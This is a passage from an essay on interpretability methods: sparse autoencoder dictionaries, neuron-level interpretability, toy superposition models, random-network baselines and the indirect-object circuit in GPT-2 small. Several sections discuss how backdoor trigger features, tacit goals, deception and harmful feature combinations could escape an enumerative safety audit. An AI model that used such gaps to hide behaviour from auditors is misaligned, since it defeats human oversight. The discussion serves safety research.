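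Bushnaq's more lasting point is that even a small rise in loss, the score researchers often report, can mean that a lot is missing. An increase from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because improvements get harder to obtain as the loss falls. He thought a dictionary could capture only half of a network's features, or even a tenth, and still raise the loss by just a small fraction of a unit. Leo Gao basically agreed and said that one common way of reporting the score gives misleadingly large numbers.

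Omitting a rare feature from the dictionary barely changes the average loss. If a feature matters on one token in a million, and omitting it raises the loss on that token by 5, the average loss rises by only 0.000005. A feature that responds to a secret trigger phrase might be far rarer than that, and if the phrase never occurs in the text used to train the dictionary, training does not reward the sparse autoencoder for including the feature. The hidden behaviours that a safety team most wants to rule out are therefore likely to be among the hardest to find by this method.

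### Whether the entries are the network's own

There may not be one correct list to complete. Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same network, differing only in their random starting values, learn feature dictionaries that overlap only partly. Some disagreement would be harmless if both dictionaries were incomplete samples from the same underlying set, since researchers could merge them. The disagreement is more worrying if the dictionaries divide up the same activity in different ways.

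A larger dictionary doesn't necessarily give a complete list of a network's features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes separately, with six features in all. A larger dictionary may instead have nine entries, one for each coloured shape, because it can then describe a red circle with one entry instead of two. It would look more detailed but miss that the network handles colour and shape independently. In the extreme case, a dictionary could have one entry for every activation in its training data, which would cover those data completely without explaining them.

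The usual scores also don't reliably separate what a network has learned from patterns already present in its input. Sparse autoencoders can do well on some of those scores even when applied to a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. Some entries from trained networks clearly reflect learned computation, but a good average score doesn't identify which ones.

By 2026 several groups were asking whether researchers needed the dictionaries. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary neurons were as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features, and used them to trace circuits. According to the title of *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". If that's right, some of the features researchers thought they had discovered were neurons they could have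 listed from the start.

### The strong feature hypothesis

Even a perfect dictionary of features would be of limited use if some of what a network does never appears as a feature. A member of Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, writing in a personal capacity, argued that enumerative safety depends on a strong feature hypothesis that is probably false. The critic accepts the weak version, that networks represent many things as directions in their activations, which has considerable evidence behind it. Under the strong version, networks represent everything this way. Enumerative safety also seems to require that people can understand each direction on its own. If both assumptions held, a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe the network.

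People can't always understand each part of a computer program in isolation. For example, a program that repeats an operation ten times may keep a counter. The counter has a definite role, but it corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output, and someone who looks only at the inputs for which it reads 7 may never guess what it is. A network could have features like this. Researchers who label each feature by the text that activates it most strongly would find them hard to label, and might discard them as noise.

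A second objection, which the critic takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, concerns knowledge that a system has without storing it in any particular place. A chess program may choose one move over another because a search through many later positions favoured it. The program clearly acts on a preference for that move, but it may have no internal part that represents the reason. A bacterium also behaves in ways that help it reproduce without representing reproduction as a goal. If a network could pursue a goal in this tacit way, researchers could read the entire list of its features without finding the goal.

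The critic would be surprised to find a literal search procedure like the chess program's in a language model's weights, so the example shows only that such a thing is possible. A defender of enumeration could also reply that a tacit goal still has to work through particular steps, and that a full list would include the features active at each one. That seems right, but every feature on the list might be harmless on its own while the goal emerged from how the network used them together. The defender's argument would then depend entirely on the assumption that safe features combine safely.

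There is also evidence that networks do not represent everything as single directions. Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* collects examples in which the days of the week and the months of the year form loops in a network's activations, years form smooth curves, and colours lie on surfaces organized by hue, saturation and lightness. A list of features could include a loop as one entry, "day of the week", but a sparse autoencoder built from single directions may split it into several. The length of the list then depends more on the autoencoder than on the network.

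### Cammarata's return to neurons

If each neuron had one meaning, much of this trouble would disappear. The 2022 paper already noted that in a network without superposition, researchers could list the features by listing the neurons. It also said that large language models were unlikely to be like that.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI startup Goodfire, argued that neural networks are mostly clean. He had helped to establish the opposite view. In 2020 he, Olah and others published a study of InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, that presented a neuron responding to both cat faces and the fronts of cars as a sign of arbitrary mixing. He now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape they share. Pool-table corners and the noses of bullet trains also activate it, while round shapes inhibit it. According to HeadTopics'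 *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he revised the essay on October 30 to clarify that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature.

Cammarata's case also rests on comparisons between networks. He retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 percent were in the new version. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small versions had coarser concepts. A small network might have one neuron for cars in general where a larger one had several for particular kinds. The small versions weren't full of the mixtures we would expect if networks packed unrelated things together when they ran short of neurons.

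Cammarata and his colleagues used AI tools to examine neurons in language models. They treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a Chinese open-weight model, they estimated that about 90 percent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. Cammarata reports similar results for networks with up to trillions of parameters.

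He attributes the offshoots to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron extends from one pattern to nearby ones as training continues. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think the combination was arbitrary. The blogger thezvi quotes another case from the essay, in which a neuron fired on "pr", some encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. The addresses contained "pr" words once decoded, and so did the Bengali once translated.

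Each of these stories is persuasive, but a clever enough interpreter can find a common thread in many random collections. The retrained image networks are better evidence because they test a prediction on which the two theories differ. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to the essay, also included random directions as a baseline and tested whether short descriptions could predict how neurons fire. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) summarizes the result as showing that the descriptions can predict and simulate strong activations.

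### How clean is 90 percent?

Attention focused on the jump from 1.7 percent, the share of neurons that Cammarata's project at OpenAI found interpretable in 2023, to 90 percent. thezvi points out that the two figures aren't directly comparable. The older one was for GPT-2 XL, a network from 2019, and the project used different tools and a different standard. For a fairer comparison, Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata now puts the share at about 70 percent in a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL. The network didn't change between 2023 and 2026, so most of the increase must come from better tools or a looser standard.

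Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind told reporters that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look mixed to him, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He thinks the work is interesting but doesn't significantly change the big picture. Cammarata concedes that the percentage depends on how far one looks into weak activations and on what one counts as a single thing, and says he included a number mainly because early readers felt lost without one. He is more confident that most neurons are not arbitrary mixtures. In the small samples he has examined closely, about 97 percent were not, at least when strongly active.

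*Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, indirectly quotes two harsher critics. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of top networks. The two percentages don't really conflict, since one can know the main function of most neurons and still know very little about how they work together.

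Some independent evidence supports the central claim. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined both what makes neurons fire and what they add to a network's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases. This is a somewhat different test, because a neuron could still contribute two unrelated concepts at different times. But if it rarely contributes both at once, the context usually determines which one applies.

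Even if a network's MLP neurons had no superposition, other parts of the network still might. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, accepts something like superposition in the residual stream, the running list of numbers to which each layer adds its output. She doesn't expect it in the neurons, because interference everywhere would cause too much noise and compression is much more necessary in the residual stream. If she's right, researchers could catalogue every neuron perfectly and still lack a list of the features in the residual stream.

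### How far this helps the safety argument

Cammarata's work most strongly supports the assumption that researchers can list all the features. Researchers know how many neurons a network has (307,200 in GPT-2 XL), so a list of them can't omit one by accident, whereas a sparse autoencoder with 34 million entries might be missing most of the features. Neurons also exist whether or not a rare input has ever activated them. Both facts make the inclusion rule far easier to satisfy, at least for the part of the computation that happens in neurons.

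Researchers still get the labels, however, by watching neurons respond to data, which can miss rare responses. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado that has a rare second mode for "Tornado". That mode is harmless, but a dangerous one could be just as rare. If 2 to 4 percent of the poles in a network like Qwen3-32B were not yet understood, that would leave 20,000 to 40,000 per million, which is a small remainder for ordinary science but a very large one for a worst-case guarantee.

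Researchers can't rule out dangerous neurons by sampling. Suppose they pick 500 neurons at random from GPT-2 XL, understand every one perfectly and find that none is dangerous. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, they can conclude only that fewer than about 0.6 percent of the neurons are dangerous, which could still be roughly 1,800 neurons. They would have to judge all 307,200, presumably with AI agents doing most of the work, and they'd need a way to find the agents' mistakes.

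Removing weakly active neurons and measuring the loss has the same weakness. Tigges and colleagues kept only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons per layer on each token, in a network that sends each token through a few selected blocks of neurons, and the loss rose by only 2.9 percent. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit on the rise in loss to 23 networks. Larger networks needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest network to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number of neurons needed per token rose about twentyfold. A larger network's neurons may therefore have narrower meanings, even though many more of them are in use at once. A small average rise in loss doesn't rule out a few tokens on which the discarded neurons mattered a great deal.

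Readable labels also don't tell a researcher which neurons are safe. Shone and Dunlap give the example of a neuron that pushes a network toward the word "John", both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John. Even with a better description, it's hard to say whether the neuron is safe, since it can help with a Bible quiz or with a question about breaking into a computer. In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that selected neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons did help an auditor find hidden behaviours in networks that had received extra training. This is useful for safety work, but finding something bad doesn't show that nothing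 bad remains, which is what enumerative safety requires.

### Dangerous combinations

The assumption that safe features combine safely has the least evidence. According to Hindustan Times, Nanda objected to Cammarata that a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a representation of socks. In this deliberately silly example, neither feature would look suspicious to someone going through the list.

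A very small network can behave like this. Let *a* and *b* be two features that are each 0 or 1, and suppose a later step computes

harm = max(0, *a* + *b* − 1.5)

The result is 0 when either feature is on alone and 0.5 when both are on. A researcher who tests the features separately will judge both safe. Testing pairs would catch this case, but a list of 34 million features has nearly 600 trillion pairs, and larger combinations could cause the same problem.

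A decent reply is that the later step in this example is itself a neuron, which fires only when *a* and *b* are both on. If the list covers every layer, it includes that neuron, and the neuron's label ought to reveal the danger. More generally, when a network uses a combination, one might expect a later unit to respond to it. Researchers would then need to check only the list, not the trillions of pairs.

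The evidence on how often this happens is mixed. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a network get a fact wrong, so a single fact may have no one unit that represents it. But the neurons involved generally represented related concepts, which is encouraging because it means a distributed fact can leave readable traces. It's less clear that a harmful plan would do the same. A plan can also extend over many steps of generated text, with the network taking its earlier output as input, so that no unit has to represent the whole plan at any one time.

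In a passage that thezvi quotes, Cammarata calls deception a useful initial frame but doesn't expect to find a single neuron for it. He says the parts that contribute to it probably have a finer structure, which researchers will have to examine. He proposes mapping the whole network, because each neuron that researchers understand constrains what its neighbours could be doing. He suggests that understanding all of a network may be easier than understanding only the parts that matter most for safety. That would give researchers a reason to pursue completeness even if they had given up on a guarantee, but their map would have to show how the neurons work together as well as name each one.

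## Simplicity: toy networks and short descriptions

A map of every neuron and its connections would be enormous. Some researchers instead study descriptions that leave out nearly everything. Under the simplicity ideal, leaving out detail is a merit as long as the description still behaves roughly as the target does, even if it isn't numerically accurate.

### Two uses for a simple description

Weisberg says such descriptions are useful for teaching and for testing a general idea in a minimal model that contains little besides that idea.

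Weisberg's teaching example is the chemist G. N. Lewis's electron-pair model, in which students draw a chemical bond as a pair of electrons that two atoms share. In methane, carbon has four outer electrons and each of the four hydrogen atoms has one, so a student can pair up all eight and correctly predict four bonds. Real electrons, however, spread over the molecule, and the atoms stay together because that arrangement has less energy than separate atoms would. The diagram leaves out energy, so it gives the right number of bonds but doesn't explain why they form. This omission can lead to errors, as it does for oxygen. The usual diagram pairs every electron, but two electrons in each oxygen molecule are unpaired, which is why a magnet attracts liquid oxygen.

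Someone who follows the 1-causal ideal would have to reject the diagram as an explanation of bonding. Under simplicity it does very well.

Interpretability has similar classroom examples. In some networks, taking the direction for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives roughly the direction for "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) uses this example to introduce the idea that features are directions. The example conveys the idea quickly but leaves out how a network computes those directions or uses them. Most of the paper belongs to Weisberg's second use.

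### The toy networks

The idea they wanted to test was superposition. A purely linear network can do no better than store as many features as it has dimensions, so it wasn't obvious that any network could store more. Elhage and colleagues built about the smallest network that might do it:

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*)

Here *x* is a list of *n* feature values. *W* is a table of weights that converts them into a shorter list of *m* numbers, and each column of *W* is the direction for one feature. *W*ᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped, and it expands the short list back to *n* numbers. The constants in *b* shift the results, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output *x*′ is the network's reconstruction of *x*.

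The researchers made up the data. Each feature is 0 with probability *S*, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Each also has an importance *I*, and training minimizes the total of

*I*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ)²

over all features and inputs. One experiment used 20 features and 5 dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. Elhage and colleagues varied the sparsity and also trained a version without the ReLU. They measured the length of each feature's column in *W*, which shows whether the network stores that feature, and how much the other columns overlap with it.

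The version without the ReLU always stored the five most important features and ignored the rest. The ReLU version did the same when every feature was always on. As the features became rarer, it stored more than five by letting them overlap, starting with the less important ones. It first arranged them in pairs pointing in opposite directions, then in more complicated shapes as they became rarer still. A network with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved similarly. The researchers also got toy networks to compute absolute values in superposition, which led them to suggest that real networks may be noisy imitations of much larger ones.

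Rarity matters because two features that share one dimension cause errors only when they occur together. Suppose a network stores the single number *x*₁ − *x*₂, and *b* is zero. Its outputs are then ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) and ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁). If only the first feature is on, at 0.8, the outputs are 0.8 and 0, which are both correct. Without the ReLU, the second output would be −0.8. If both features are on, at 0.8 and 0.5, the outputs are 0.3 and 0, which are both wrong.

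Suppose that the two features are independent and equally important, and that each is on with probability *p*. The average squared error from sharing is *p*²/3. If the network stores only the first feature and always outputs the average value of the second, the error is *p*/3 − *p*²/4. Sharing is better when

*p*²/3 < *p*/3 − *p*²/4, that is, when *p* < 4/7

When each feature is on a tenth of the time, sharing reduces the error to about a ninth of what it would be without sharing. If the second feature is only a tenth as important as the first, sharing reduces the error only when *p* is below 0.16. This fits the finding that the most important features are the last to share.

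### Whether real networks work this way

Elhage and colleagues think their results show that neural networks use superposition under at least some conditions, since their toy models are themselves neural networks. But they say it is "very unclear" what generalizes to real networks.

Rohwer and Rice propose a fourth kind of idealization for work like this, hypothetical pattern idealization. The modeller builds a scenario that may match no real system, to find out whether a general pattern could arise. Besides the Hawk-Dove game, they discuss a model by the economist Thomas Schelling. He placed two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and moved any coin if fewer than about 30 percent of its neighbours were of its own kind. The coins ended up segregated. Many people had apparently assumed that segregated neighbourhoods must result from explicitly racist preferences. Schelling showed that a mild preference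 for similar neighbours could be enough, though he didn't show how any actual city became segregated.

Rohwer and Rice call such a model explanatory but not an explanation. It can justify true beliefs that help answer a why-question without accurately representing the causes in any real case. More realistic detail would not make it better at this, because its simplifications let it cover many very different cases. Rohwer and Rice add that Weisberg never claimed his list was exhaustive, so they are extending his account more than criticizing it.

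Like Schelling's checkerboard, the toy networks show that a phenomenon is possible, in this case superposition. Anyone can train a toy network and observe superposition in it, whereas nobody can observe an infinitely large population of hawks and doves. It is a hypothesis that language models meet the same conditions, with many more useful features than dimensions and most of those features rare.

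A defender of toy networks might say that they explain what happens in large ones. *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* describes some philosophers' view that an idealized model can explain if it correctly describes the factors that make a difference and distorts only irrelevant ones. To check whether a distortion is irrelevant, one replaces the false assumption with a correct one and sees whether the predictions change much. Perhaps sparsity and the ReLU make the difference in both toy and language models, and the made-up feature values are irrelevant. Elhage and colleagues say that their choice of a uniform distribution for these values was arbitrary.

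Rohwer and Rice consider a similar defence of the Hawk-Dove game, that it accurately represents natural selection as a general type of cause. They answer that no real population undergoes the type of selection in the game. The same objection is harder to make against toy networks, because they share matrix multiplication and gradient-based training with language models.

There is some evidence for the defender. Olah and colleagues trained two toy networks from different random starting points, each with 100 features in 20 dimensions, and plotted the virtual weights of one against those of the other. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights were unrelated. An earlier comparison of one-layer language models had produced a similar plot. But this resemblance is weaker evidence than it would be if it had appeared without tuning. Olah and colleagues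 stopped the training early because this made the toy networks look more like the language models, and they found it tricky to choose settings that reproduced the overlap in size between useful and interfering weights.

They also tried features that weren't independent, split into two groups that never occur together. The weights between the groups had a very different distribution from the weights within each group. Features of real text are not independent, so assuming independence isn't harmless, at least for predicting which features interfere with each other. Cammarata's small image networks are also a problem for the defender, because they were short of neurons but showed little arbitrary mixing.

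The toy networks still show that superposition can happen, but all this makes them a weak basis for explaining why a particular neuron in a language model responds to two concepts. Researchers who train sparse autoencoders to undo superposition need something closer to such an explanation.

### Simplicity as a sign of truth

Scientists often treat simplicity as a reason to prefer one theory over another, though nobody thinks a Lewis diagram is true because it is short. The idea, now known as Ockham's razor, is that the simplest theory consistent with the data is the best one, other things being equal. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* traces this idea back at least to Aristotle. Someone who has simplicity as a goal can knowingly accept a false description, but someone who treats it as a sign of truth has to show that short descriptions are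 more often right.

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat simplicity as a sign of truth. They define an explanatory virtue as a property that reliably indicates that an explanation is true, and they distinguish virtues from whatever researchers happen to value. In one case they discuss, two research groups studied how a network solved an algorithmic task. Each group found a mechanism that looked valid, but the two mechanisms were inconsistent. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want a way to settle such cases.

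Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect virtues from four philosophical accounts of explanation and consider three the most important for choosing between explanations: simplicity, success on new data and being hard to vary. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit to it would raise the score

log(probability of the data given the explanation) − complexity of the explanation

With both terms measured in bits, an exception that adds 20 bits of complexity has to make the data about a million times more probable to be worth including. The score therefore penalizes exceptions added just to rescue a failing explanation.

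The formula needs a measure of complexity, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that how to measure simplicity is still an open question in interpretability. The choice of measure can determine which explanation ranks highest. For the network that represents colour and shape separately, a dictionary of nine coloured shapes is simpler than the correct dictionary of six features if one counts only the entries active at once, but not if one counts all the entries.

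A simpler account of a network isn't obviously more likely to be true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give some reason to think it is, because they say networks develop internal structures that compress information as they learn to generalize. If the network has found a short method, as with modular addition, a short account of it has a good chance of being right. But ordinary training rewards a low loss, and a mechanism that takes a thousand pages to describe may achieve a low loss just as well. Training also leaves behind interference weights and backup mechanisms, and an account that omits them is simpler than the network is.

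### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found spots in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotional content of the pictures. The analysis had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has similar problems, some of them harder to fix.

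The researchers demonstrate this with BERT, an older language network, after replacing all its weights with random numbers. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and found patterns in the activations that correlated with whether the review was positive. They also trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from the activations, and it did better than one would expect from a network that had learned nothing.

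The correlations are easy to explain. Anyone who tests 600 patterns at the usual 5 percent threshold should expect about 30 to pass by luck, and a standard correction would remove most of them. The probe's result is harder to explain. A random network still turns different words into different numbers, so a sentence containing "dreadful" produces different activations from one containing "delightful". The probe can then learn which activations go with which label, using information that was already in the review.

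The researchers therefore propose comparing a trained network with random networks as well as with random guessing. One applies the same method to *B* copies of the network with randomized weights and computes

*p* = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (*B* + 1)

A low *p* means random copies rarely do as well as the trained network. With 20 copies, the lowest possible *p* is 1/21, just under 0.05, so the test can take fairly little compute.

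They tried it on the ordinary trained BERT with 1,000 sentences and 100 random copies. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. When they tested for parts of speech instead, only the middle layers passed. Failing means the probe's accuracy is poor evidence that the network learned to compute the information. The layer may still contain it, since much of it is already available in the numbers that stand for each word.

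A serious problem for simplicity as an ideal is that it has no rule for rejecting a linear probe on a random network as an account of how that network handles sentiment. A linear probe just multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, so it is about as simple as an explanation can be. Even on a random network, a probe can be short and roughly match the pattern in the data.

Simplicity can also mislead researchers about networks that have learned something. Suppose that two parts, *a* and *b*, each copy the same positive input, and the output is the larger of the two. "The output comes from *a*" and "the output comes from *b*" are equally short, and either part can produce the right output without the other. A preference for the shortest explanation gives no reason to choose one over the other, and it rules out the correct but longer account that either part is enough. *The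 Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes a similarly symmetric case, and cites work that found many incompatible circuits even after selecting for circuit faithfulness and small size. A comparison with random networks wouldn't settle such cases, because the trained network may use all the competing mechanisms. The researchers recommend more targeted interventions and reporting every explanation that still fits.

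### A goal or a limit

In that paper, simplicity is one way to narrow the set of explanations that researchers consider. Most interpretability programs seem to use it this way. If simplicity were the only aim of a sparse autoencoder, the best one would leave every dictionary entry inactive. Researchers who look for minimal circuits remove parts to isolate causes, and those who decompose a network's weights use minimality to choose among decompositions that already add up to the original weights.

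Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask, in effect, what use a highly complex abstraction would be when the network itself is already a causal model. That is a good reason to limit an explanation's length, but not to keep shortening one that people can already understand.

Toy networks are the main exception, because their simplicity is deliberate and permanent. Even with a thousand times more computing power, their builders would have little reason to make them bigger, since the version with 80 features mostly looked like a rescaled copy of the version with 20. Still, no major program appears to pursue simplicity for its own sake. Elhage and colleagues built their toy networks to learn what to expect when reverse-engineering real ones, so the simplicity serves a program with a different ideal.

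## The 1-causal ideal and minimal circuits

The search for minimal circuits comes closest to the 1-causal ideal, under which the best description of a phenomenon includes its primary causes and nothing else. Researchers choose one behaviour of a network, discard the parts that don't contribute to it, and hope that the remaining parts are its causes. Like a chemist who draws a Lewis diagram, they want a short explanation, but they shorten it to isolate the causes.

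Unlike simplicity, the 1-causal ideal rules out short descriptions that get the causes wrong, so researchers need a way to tell which factors are causes.

### Strevens's removal test

Weisberg cites the philosopher Michael Strevens's work as an example of this kind of idealization. In *Mackie Remixed*, Strevens (2007) takes a test for causes from an older theory by John Mackie. The test starts with a list of true conditions that together guarantee an event. A condition on the list is a cause if the others don't guarantee the event without it. A condition has to pass on only one such list, so it can be a cause even if a longer list would make it redundant.

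In one of Strevens's examples, a prince throws a cannonball at a jar and breaks it. The list of conditions includes the throw, the position of the jar, the absence of anything in the way and the relevant laws of physics. Without the throw, the list no longer guarantees that the jar breaks, so the throw counts as a cause. Gravity does too. Removing gravity from the list leaves it unspecified rather than denying it, so gravity could be strong enough to pull the ball down before it reaches the jar.

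Strevens also considers making a condition less specific. If the ball weighed exactly 2 kg, the list can instead give its weight as between 1 and 10 kg, and the jar still has to break. The ball's rough weight therefore made a difference to the breaking, but its exact weight didn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* makes the same point about a shattered window. Most details of the impact affect how the window shatters, but they can be left out when explaining only why it shattered at all.

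Strevens also restricts the test to conditions that describe a real causal influence on the event. Suppose two horns on opposite sides of the Bosphorus always sound at the same moment, and each calls out the soldiers on its own side. From the sound of the European horn, we can reliably infer that the Asian soldiers assembled, but it didn't cause them to, because they couldn't hear it. The question-mark rule for the small network with output 10*a* + 2*b* + 0.1*c* also fails because the question mark never affected the output.

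Strevens's test keeps only *a* in the explanation of why that network's output exceeds 5. Ablation with the average missed *a* because ablation requires a specific replacement value, and the average happened to be high enough to keep the output above 5. Strevens's test leaves the value of *a* open, so it could be 0, and the output would then not be guaranteed to exceed 5.

### How finely to describe the phenomenon

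Weisberg uses sex ratios to show that the right set of causes also depends on how precisely one describes the phenomenon. The biologist Ronald Fisher needed very few facts to explain why so many species have about as many males as females. Every child has one father and one mother. If 100 males and 200 females have 300 children between them, the average male has 3 children and the average female has 1.5, so parents who produce mostly sons can expect more grandchildren. An inherited tendency to have sons will spread until males are no longer scarce. The same happens in reverse when females are scarce.

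Fisher's argument about scarcity is not enough to explain why humans have about 105 boys for every 100 girls at birth. That explanation needs further causes, perhaps that more boys die before their parents have finished raising them. An explanation of why the ratio is roughly even would not need that fact.

Similarly, "the language model gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one" and "the language model favors the right name by odds of 35 to 1" describe different phenomena. A part that only lowers the network's confidence could be irrelevant to the first phenomenon but essential to the second.

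### A circuit for choosing a name

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for the causes of a single behaviour in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The task is called indirect object identification because Mary is the indirect object of the sentence.

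They generated sentences from 15 templates and a list of 100 first names. They measured performance by the logit difference, which is the network's raw score for the right name minus its raw score for the wrong one. Across 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the right name. The network gave the right name the higher score 99.3 percent of the time.

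The explanation is about attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from earlier words to later ones. Wang and colleagues concluded that 26 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small carry out a simple procedure: find the names, rule out the one that occurs twice, and output the remaining one.

| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
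| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before |
| Induction heads | 4 | Detect the same thing with help from the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Push the output away from the name they attend to |
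| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Take over the copying if the name movers are missing |

Most heads matter only at particular words, and the circuit includes 1.1 percent of all pairs of a head and a word.

The researchers started at the output and worked backwards. They ran the network on one of their sentences but replaced a single head's activity, along one chosen path, with the activity that head had produced for a similar sentence with three unrelated names. If the logit difference fell sharply, that path had been carrying information the task required. This procedure, called path patching, led them first to the name movers, then to the heads that influence the name movers, and so on.

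They also checked whether the name mover heads copy names. When they passed names through the weights that a name mover uses for copying, the same name was among the top five predictions more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

The S-inhibition heads turned out to send two signals, one about where the first "John" stands and one about the name itself. By swapping in activity from altered sentences, Wang and colleagues could change either signal separately. The results roughly fit the formula

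logit difference ≈ 2.31*s* + 0.99*t*

where *s* is 1 for the correct position and −1 for the other name's position, and *t* is 1 for the correct name, 0 for an unrelated one and −1 for the other name. With both signals reversed, the formula gives −3.30. The measured value was −3.16, so the network now preferred "John". This is strong evidence that the signals are causes, because changing them reverses the outcome by about the expected amount.

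The explanation also led to a new prediction that if the network rules out whichever name occurs twice, it should have trouble when both names do. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt, and the network chose the wrong name 23 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4 percent. They concede that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

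### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To score a circuit *C* against the whole network *M*, the researchers replaced the activity of every head outside *C* with an average. *F*(*C*) is the resulting logit difference, and *F*(*M*) is the original 3.56. They then defined three criteria:

- **Circuit faithfulness:** |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| should be small.
- **Circuit completeness:** for every set *K* of parts in the circuit, |*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)| should be small.
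- **Minimality:** for every part *v* in the circuit, there should be some set *K* for which |*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*C* without *K* and *v*)| is large.

The gap in faithfulness was 0.46, or 13 percent of 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87 percent of the network's performance. Faithfulness is a fairly loose fidelity rule because it compares averages. A circuit that overshot on half the sentences and undershot on the other half could get a perfect score.

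Circuit completeness and minimality belong to the inclusion rule. Completeness tests whether a circuit is missing parts, and minimality tests whether it has unnecessary ones. Circuit completeness has little to do with Weisberg's ideal of completeness. A circuit for choosing names can be complete in Wang and colleagues' sense even if it omits how the network closes brackets or translates a word into French.

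Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a simpler one of 13 heads, which left out the backup heads, the negative name movers and three heads that attend less sharply than the others in their groups. The simpler circuit matched the network's average behaviour better than the full circuit did, with a faithfulness gap of only 0.1, so someone who followed the simplicity ideal would have had good reason to prefer it. Wang and colleagues preferred the full circuit because the simpler one and the network behaved differently once they removed heads from both. They evidently cared more about identifying the causes than about brevity.

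"Interpretability in the Wild" is also generous about what counts as a cause. Every part of the circuit passed the minimality test, but the effect of some parts was only about 1 percent of the original logit difference, and "primary cause" sounds stricter than that. The negative name movers are a harder case because they work against the right answer. They help explain why the logit difference is 3.56 rather than something higher, but they seem no more relevant to why "Mary" beats "John" than a headwind is to why a ball reached the jar.

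The explanation leaves out the layers of neurons between the attention heads. The researchers never ablated these layers when scoring the circuit, although the network can't do the task if one removes all of them after the first. In Strevens's term, the researchers "framework" these layers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this means taking part of a causal story for granted in order to get the rest right. That is legitimate, but the explanation would be deeper if someone filled in the missing part. Leo Gao is demanding this when he complains that a well-known circuit ignores the neurons.

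### Backup heads

Most surprisingly, removing all three name movers at once reduced the logit difference by only 5 percent. Other heads, some of which had contributed a little before, took over the copying. A researcher who judged the name movers only by removing them would have concluded that they hardly matter.

This can mislead when a network has two redundant parts. Suppose parts *p* and *q* are both on, and the score is 4 if at least one is on and 0 otherwise. Removing a part means switching it off.

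| Removed | Score of the whole network | Score of the circuit {*p*} | Score of the circuit {*p*, *q*} |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| *p* | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| *q* | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| *p* and *q* | 0 | 0 | 0 |

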